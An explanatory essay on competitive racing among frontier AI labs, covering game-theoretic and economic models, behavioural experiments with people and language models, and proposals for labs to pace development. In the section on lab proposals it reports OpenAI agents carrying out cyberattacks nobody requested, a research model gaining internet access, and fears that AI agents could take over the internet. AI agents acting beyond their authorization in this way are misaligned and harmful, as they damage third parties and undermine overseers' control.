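# How Regulation and International Institutions Affect the Race to Build Frontier AI

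## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. In late 2026 three companies lead that work: OpenAI (which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). People in the field call such companies labs. Labs behind the leaders include Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. The Chinese labs mostly release "open-weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, while the American leaders mostly sell access to their models without releasing the parameters.

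The "race" refers to two overlapping contests. Companies compete with one another for customers and capital. *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, reports that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. The United States and China also compete for economic and military advantage. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", a phrase that *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes in order to criticize it. In both contests, much of the talk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work.

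AI developers are racing, rather than just competing, when they build faster or with less care because a rival might otherwise get ahead. Two news sites do the same when each publishes a rumour unchecked for fear that the other will post it first. The prize is what a developer gains by being first, in profit, market position or national power. A contest is winner-takes-all if the first to finish gets most or all of the prize. Competition for a single job works this way, since the runner-up gets nothing even if the decision was close.

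A hazard externality is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, and that the developer has no self-interested reason to consider. For example, a driver who speeds down a residential street gets the whole benefit of arriving two minutes sooner, while children on the pavement bear part of the risk.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether racing makes sense for a lab depends on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two standard models of this situation. Suppose that labs A and B each choose either to hold back (test for longer, release later) or to race. The numbers below are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. Each payoff takes into account the danger to that lab, but not the danger to anyone else.

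| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If lab B holds back, lab A gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2, although each would have gotten 4 if both had held back. An unenforced promise to hold back doesn't change this, because each lab does better by breaking it whether or not the other keeps its own.

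| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here A does best to hold back if B holds back (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 0). A and B can settle into both holding back or both racing, depending on how much they trust each other. If A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is the better choice for A only if *p* is above two-thirds.

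The two tables differ only in the payoff to a lab that races while its rival holds back, which is 5 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt. A bigger prize raises this payoff. A bigger hazard externality also raises it, because more of the danger then falls on others and the lab doesn't count it. The payoff is lower when rivals can copy the lab's work quickly.

Rules can also change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty on racing worth between 1 and 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Labs in a stag hunt may need little more than good evidence about each other's conduct to hold back, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs.

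Neither table is a forecast, because there are more than two real labs and they compete again with every release. But it is probably realistic that changing a single number can change the outcome. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) treat races, concentrated power and cooperation as possible results of the same interacting incentives, and expect that small changes in incentives or regulation may have large effects.

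### Is "race" the right word?

Some researchers think the word "race" is misleading. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) checked the phrase "arms race" against a 1970s definition, which requires rival states' military spending to grow abnormally fast at the same time. Under that definition, normal growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, rather than a weapon.

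Four companies plan to spend $650 billion this year, 130 times the earlier spending figure, though the two sums measure different things. Scharre had already noted that most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so counting it makes the word "arms" in "arms race" less apt. CEPA's *AI and arms races* similarly argues that the leading companies seek profit and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success.

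None of this rules out corner-cutting. Scharre himself preferred the term "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself leave others less secure, and he feared that belief in a race would lead armed forces to skimp on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

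Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disputes the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence. In a 2025 paper he concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the line with approval. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke reported finding no Chinese crash programme or national target for AGI, and said most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was near. Beijing's stated priority was to get existing AI into use across the economy. On their account, American companies are racing each other to AGI.

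*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, reports that China's main plan for adopting AI does not mention AGI and that its government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI. It also describes what American companies have gained from the story of a race. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan named China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every policy request. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

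This is good evidence about motives but weaker evidence about China. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, reply that China is pursuing both practical AI and AGI, with state support and by several routes, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world. A government might also leave an ambitious programme out of its published plans. Compute is harder to hide, and Chinese labs have far less of it than American ones. But American export controls on chips explain part of that gap, so it does not prove that China's ambitions are modest. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warned that it might feel compelled to start if the American story became widely accepted.

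Arbel and Tokson share that worry, and suggest that calling AI development a race may lead people to act in ways that make it one. The stag hunt shows how this could happen. With the numbers above, if such talk lowers A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back from 80 percent to 60 percent, A's best choice changes from holding back to racing, even though B's intentions and all the payoffs are unchanged. The same talk would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would race anyway.

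*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, calls the pressure to race "intense". ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk had all said that development needs to slow. It listed domestic and foreign competition and the profit motive among the obstacles. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei have also said they want to win because a more democratic world is more likely if democracies develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

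There is some reason to doubt the employees' testimony, since Arbel and Tokson describe the race as a convenient alibi for labs that neglect safety. But an employee who publicly asks for the means to slow down is asking for something that could cost the employer money, which makes the testimony more credible than a lobbying document. The testimony also doesn't contradict most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because he disputes the idea of a race between countries. "Race" seems a fair word for what the American labs are doing and a doubtful one for what the United States and China are doing about AGI, while "arms race" doesn't fit either case well.

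The testimony cannot show whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both games every player would rather all hold back than all race. The difference depends on how much a lab gains by pulling ahead alone, and there are some measurements of that gain.

### How much does the leader win?

No lab is far ahead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 in October 2026, and Google's best scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, open-weight models have trailed the frontier this year by an average of 8 points, or about four months. At that rate, Google was perhaps six weeks behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

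Labs that give away their models' weights are not far behind either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. By this measure, several flagship open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

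These figures probably understate the lag. They compare public releases, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag also varies by skill. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the gap in cybersecurity is six to seven months. When Epoch's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined work, which the leading proprietary models handled best.

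Leads shrink because methods spread, a process known as diffusion. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. But competitors learned that the approach could succeed and turned their efforts to it, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. Copying can also be more direct. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese labs used some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. Some technologies spread slowly, and Arbel and Tokson concede that the leaders in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories and craft knowledge, which are harder to copy than an algorithm.

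The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantive sellers of access to closed models, compared with a much more crowded field of open-weight developers. It says customers keep paying these sellers because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, and many people will pay for the most intelligent model available. According to Brookings, Chinese developers mostly give their models away and charge for integration and support. Customers therefore have cheaper alternatives to closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model scored three points below the leading model on a common index and cost 60 percent as much.

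The market does not look winner-takes-all. Several companies sell closed models, three of them are within weeks of one another in capability, and no lead has lasted. But customers pay more for the best model, and a company that stops improving its models soon loses its advantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic had released 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. If Anthropic had released nothing better in that time, its customers could then have downloaded an equally capable model.

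A lab that holds back alone does badly, which fits both games in the tables. The gain from racing alone looks modest because it doesn't last long, which tentatively suggests a stag hunt.

The conclusion depends on leads staying short. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the first lab to reach that point might improve its models faster than anyone could copy them. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. But *Pacing the Frontier* reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability that a 93-day lag represents. Labs act on the payoffs they expect, so a lab that expects the leader to pull too far ahead to catch is already in a prisoner's dilemma, even if this year's market looks like a stag hunt.

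## Why would competitors go faster than is safe?

Economists studied races to invent things long before AI labs existed. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms paying for research toward the same invention, with the whole prize going to the first to finish. A firm that spends more finishes sooner on average. Loury found that adding firms brings the invention forward, even though each firm then spends less. Each firm also spends more than is best for the firms as a group, because it improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances and doesn't count their loss. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the level that is best for society, and that a market may produce "excessively fast research".

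These results depend heavily on the loser getting nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) gives an example with two firms. If the loser can't copy the winner, each firm puts in about twice the effort that would be best for them jointly, and the invention arrives after three years on average instead of almost six. If copying is instant and free, each firm would rather let the other do the work, so they put in a little over half of the jointly best effort. The invention then takes almost seven years instead of almost four. Frontier AI lies between these cases, since rivals can copy the leader, but not instantly or for free.

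In patent races, going too fast wastes money. A model of AI development also needs to include possible harm from the invention itself.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this kind. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

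Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", a number that measures how much the team minds a rival winning. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower has two options:

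- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability 0.6, and the follower values that success at 0.5, so this is worth 0.3 on average.
- It can cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which gives it the higher score. This is worth almost 0.4.

If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower does better by overtaking, so the leader has to go lower to stay ahead. If the leader goes down to 0.4, the follower would have to go below 0.2 to overtake, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.2 to the follower. Letting the leader win is now worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the follower stays behind. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

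The same reasoning works for any numbers. If the leader's safety is *s*, its lead is *d* and enmity is *e*, the follower gets about *s* − *d* by overtaking and *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. The follower does better by overtaking only if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, and at an enmity of 0.2 or less the leader takes every precaution.

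Neither team wants a disaster, and the leader would win if both took every precaution. The leader skips precautions only because the follower would otherwise skip them to get ahead.

Adding teams makes this worse because the best two are likely to be closer in ability. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The paper's formula then gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. The exception is when teams know only their own abilities and ability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In general, though, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own.

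In this model, short leads have two opposing effects on safety. They make being first worth less, which works like lower enmity, but they also mean that a small cut in safety can change who wins. Safety therefore depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity. Three labs a few weeks apart could be quite careful if little depended on the order in which they finished, or very careless if they thought everything depended on it.

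The model's main omission is time. Precautions reduce a team's chance of being first but don't delay the AI, so the model can't be used to estimate how much a race speeds up development. It also leaves out ordinary reasons to hurry, such as wanting revenue sooner. If enmity is zero, every team in the model chooses complete safety, even though any risks it took would still endanger the others. In reality, a lab with no interest in beating anyone might still go too fast because it wouldn't bear all the harm from a disaster it caused (the hazard externality).

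### The prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to separate these two reasons for haste. Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to devote to making their AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

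When a lab slows down, each new level of capability arrives after more safety research and so is less dangerous, but the lab also spends more months running dangerous systems. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the added research outweighs the danger of those extra months, so delay reduces the total danger. A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of all of them.

If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and the others keep a smaller stake. Arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

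Gan's central idea is the "hurdle", the smallest reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept another month of delay. In the model, danger is the sum of each month's risk. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to a danger of 12 percent over a year, which corresponds to about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

If a common rule makes all the labs wait a month, their positions in the race don't change, and the only cost is that they get their money later. Gan puts this cost at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The labs as a group should therefore accept the delay if it cuts the total danger by at least 0.25 percentage points.

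A lab that waits alone also becomes less likely to win the prize, which costs it a further 2.5 percent of its expected earnings and brings the total cost to 2.75 percent. Its delay makes all three labs safer, but it counts only its own third of that benefit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile to the lab only if it reduces the danger by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. This is 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

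Gan then removes the two forces one at a time. In the table, "no hazard externality" means that each lab takes into account all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize. "No contest" means that the prize goes to a randomly chosen lab, regardless of when it arrives.

| | Hurdle (points per month of delay) | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
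| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, and the paper reports the other figures directly.

A common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on whether we remove the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop. If we remove the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the drop. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent and the hazard externality for 35 percent.

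The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for going faster, including the prize. The share of the speed due to the prize therefore depends on which force is considered first. Removing either force slows the labs a great deal, and labs race at half their compute only when both are present.

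### How far to trust Gan's numbers

None of these figures is an estimate of the real risk from AI. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as a scenario. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. The model therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter for labs to go this fast despite this much danger, but it can't show that the prize is why they race.

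The contest explains less of why labs go too fast when the danger is smaller, because a month of delay then prevents less harm and a smaller prize is enough to make labs refuse it. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first and 20 percent when he removes it second. The average is 44 percent, so the hazard externality explains the larger part.

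If the risk from a takeoff at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs spend more than half their compute on capability, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, but those surveys are about AI development in general, which is presumably less dangerous than a takeoff at full speed. Still, someone who considers the risk low should blame the hazard externality more, and the prize less, than Gan's headline result suggests.

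The 69 months is also not a recommendation, because the common rule in the model maximizes the labs' own payoff and ignores customers' losses from waiting and the public's losses in a catastrophe. Devoting 0.06 percent of compute to capability is close to stopping. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the labs do best by devoting 7.7 percent and finishing in 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. Labs in the model must also choose one level for the whole takeoff, while real labs would react to each other, as the two firms do in a recent model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh.

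I would put more weight on the directions of the effects than on their sizes.

In Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest cuts the share of compute that labs devote to capability from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling it raises the share to the maximum of 95 percent. Three labs race much harder than two, and four race harder still, which agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found about adding rivals. However, this result assumes that the total danger is fixed and divided among the labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried, with up to five labs.

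The model also shows why a worried lab might not slow down by itself. If one of the three labs cuts its spending to the level a common rule would set, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and that drop is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

### How people behave in a race

Formal models assume that competitors work out their best strategy, but people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an experiment that paired volunteers online to play rival technology companies. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

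In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more that round, whatever the opponent did. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

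The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a person's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups, and 64 percent of the time in a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later.

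The rules of the game may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once while the other stays safe, that player wins outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and gets about 99 units on average. Because a tiny lead wins the whole prize, taking a risk once can greatly increase a player's expected winnings, even if taking it every round would be disastrous. The market for AI models is much less winner-takes-all.

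After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players copied each other. In a simple version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for such differences between pairs.

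The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had played safe in the previous round, those who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. This result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though that difference wasn't significant. Cause and effect are hard to separate because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead.

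A setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk, so there is no hazard externality. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which fits the idea that competition alone can make people reckless. The result doesn't prove this, because every participant had a rival. To show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, the experiment would have needed a group that played without a rival.

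### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and 340 of the human players played the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was closest to the human average of 56 percent.

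A model could have a similar average to humans and still behave differently. The opponent's last move best predicted what both humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was similar to that of humans, had no single strong predictor. People also varied much more from one another than repeated runs of most models did.

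Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-loving one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies ever let AI agents make decisions of this kind, what they tell the agents about risk could matter more than which model they use.

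The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither shows the steady rise that one might expect from the formal models, but the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, so this isn't a clean test of that prediction.

The models also may not have understood the game. When the researchers tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. They ran this full test only on Qwen, so it is unclear how well the other seven models followed the race.

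## Can AI companies slow down together without a law?

Real labs can watch one another and adjust their speed, unlike the labs in Gan's model. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether firms that can do this would slow down out of self-interest, without government involvement.

### When pacing pays

In their model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems stay dangerous until safety catches up.

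A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose that α is 0.2 a year, β is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow by 0.2 − 0.1, or about 10 percent a year. If both keep to the speed of safety, their profits grow half as fast, by about 5 percent. Racing therefore adds about 5 percentage points a year to each firm's profit growth, but it also brings a risk of losing everything. If that risk is above about 5 percent a year, both firms do better when they both keep to the speed of safety.

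The general condition takes only a few steps. Profits that grow at a rate *x* and are discounted at a rate *r* are worth 1/(*r* − *x*) times their starting level. Two level firms that pace from the safety threshold therefore each get 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). If they race, a constant risk of disaster λ has the same effect as extra discounting, so each gets 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

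λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the danger grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, λ is the "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth as much as it is under the growing risk.

But two firms can be stuck in a race even when both would prefer to pace. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader can still prevent danger by keeping to the speed of safety, but only until the rival catches up. During that time, the leader's own progress adds 0.1 a year to its profits and the rival's progress takes 0.1 away, so the leader's profits stay flat instead of growing by 10 percent a year. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 0.1, or (1 − *g*)α in general.

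These two cutoffs divide markets into three regions. An outcome is stable here if neither firm could gain by changing only its own behaviour.

| Effective hazard (per year, with the numbers above) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

The middle region is a stag hunt, in which both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, then gives up and races too, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

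Firms in the middle region can keep pacing without a contract by each pacing for as long as the other does and racing forever if the other starts racing. The threat to race is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. This arrangement requires each firm to see what the other is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a while.

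Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that move no faster than safety research then give up less growth. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.75 halves both cutoffs, to 0.025 and 0.05. Patience also helps if the danger grows during a race, since patient firms care more about the later years. A more lucrative market makes pacing harder. If racing together would double both firms' profits every year, α − β would be 0.69 and the first cutoff would be 0.35, or about a 29 percent chance of disaster within a year.

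Starting late can rule out pacing. If capability is already far ahead of safety, both firms keep racing, even in a market where they could have paced from the start, because safety would take too long to catch up.

The low-risk region is the most worrying for everyone outside the firms. With a hazard of 0.04, a race has a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster within ten years, yet both firms in the example would still prefer it to pacing. A binding contract wouldn't help, because they wouldn't want to sign it. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted society's losses. A law is one way to make them do so.

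The model has only two firms and assumes that a known safety threshold separates dangerous systems from harmless ones. Real labs don't agree on a threshold or on how large the risk is, and they may not even agree on which of the model's regions they are in.

### What the labs have proposed

Because expectations matter in a stag hunt, public statements can have an effect even if they bind nobody. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down would become an option. The signatories, who included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, didn't promise to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the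 possible need to coordinate. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved the same way could take over the entire internet. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

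His plan has three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals the same day.

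The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and outlined a law based on five principles. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, describes them in more detail. Labs would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, not only before release. Government or licensed testers could block both training and release. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs. Labs would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Above certain capability levels, they could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

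Anthropic also took some steps on its own, which Amodei called experiments. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves its safeguards against misuse. It is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff into safety and security work, which in Fudenberg and Koh's terms is an attempt to raise *g*.

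### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit on 22 November. According to Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, labs would adopt common limits on capability, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where capability advances only as far as safety has.

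Pachocki mainly measures capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) says that GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when their loss fell to about 0.76.

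Pachocki admitted that publishing these numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). In the same article, an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, replied that perplexity would be a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

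Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's figures in reply and offered to collaborate, but he doubts that loss can serve as a limit by itself. Loss measures a model after pretraining but before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each lab also tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at one lab may not mean the same as 0.76 at another.

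The lack of a comparable measure matters because labs that slow down voluntarily need to know when a rival stops doing so. If a lab can keep its loss above the limit while its models become much more capable, its rivals may not notice that it has abandoned the slowdown, or may suspect it has when it hasn't. Labs could fix part of this by testing all their models on the same hidden text, but they would still need a separate measure for reinforcement learning.

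### What happens when one lab slows down?

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. Axios reported in August that the company would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to The Rupture Brief, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

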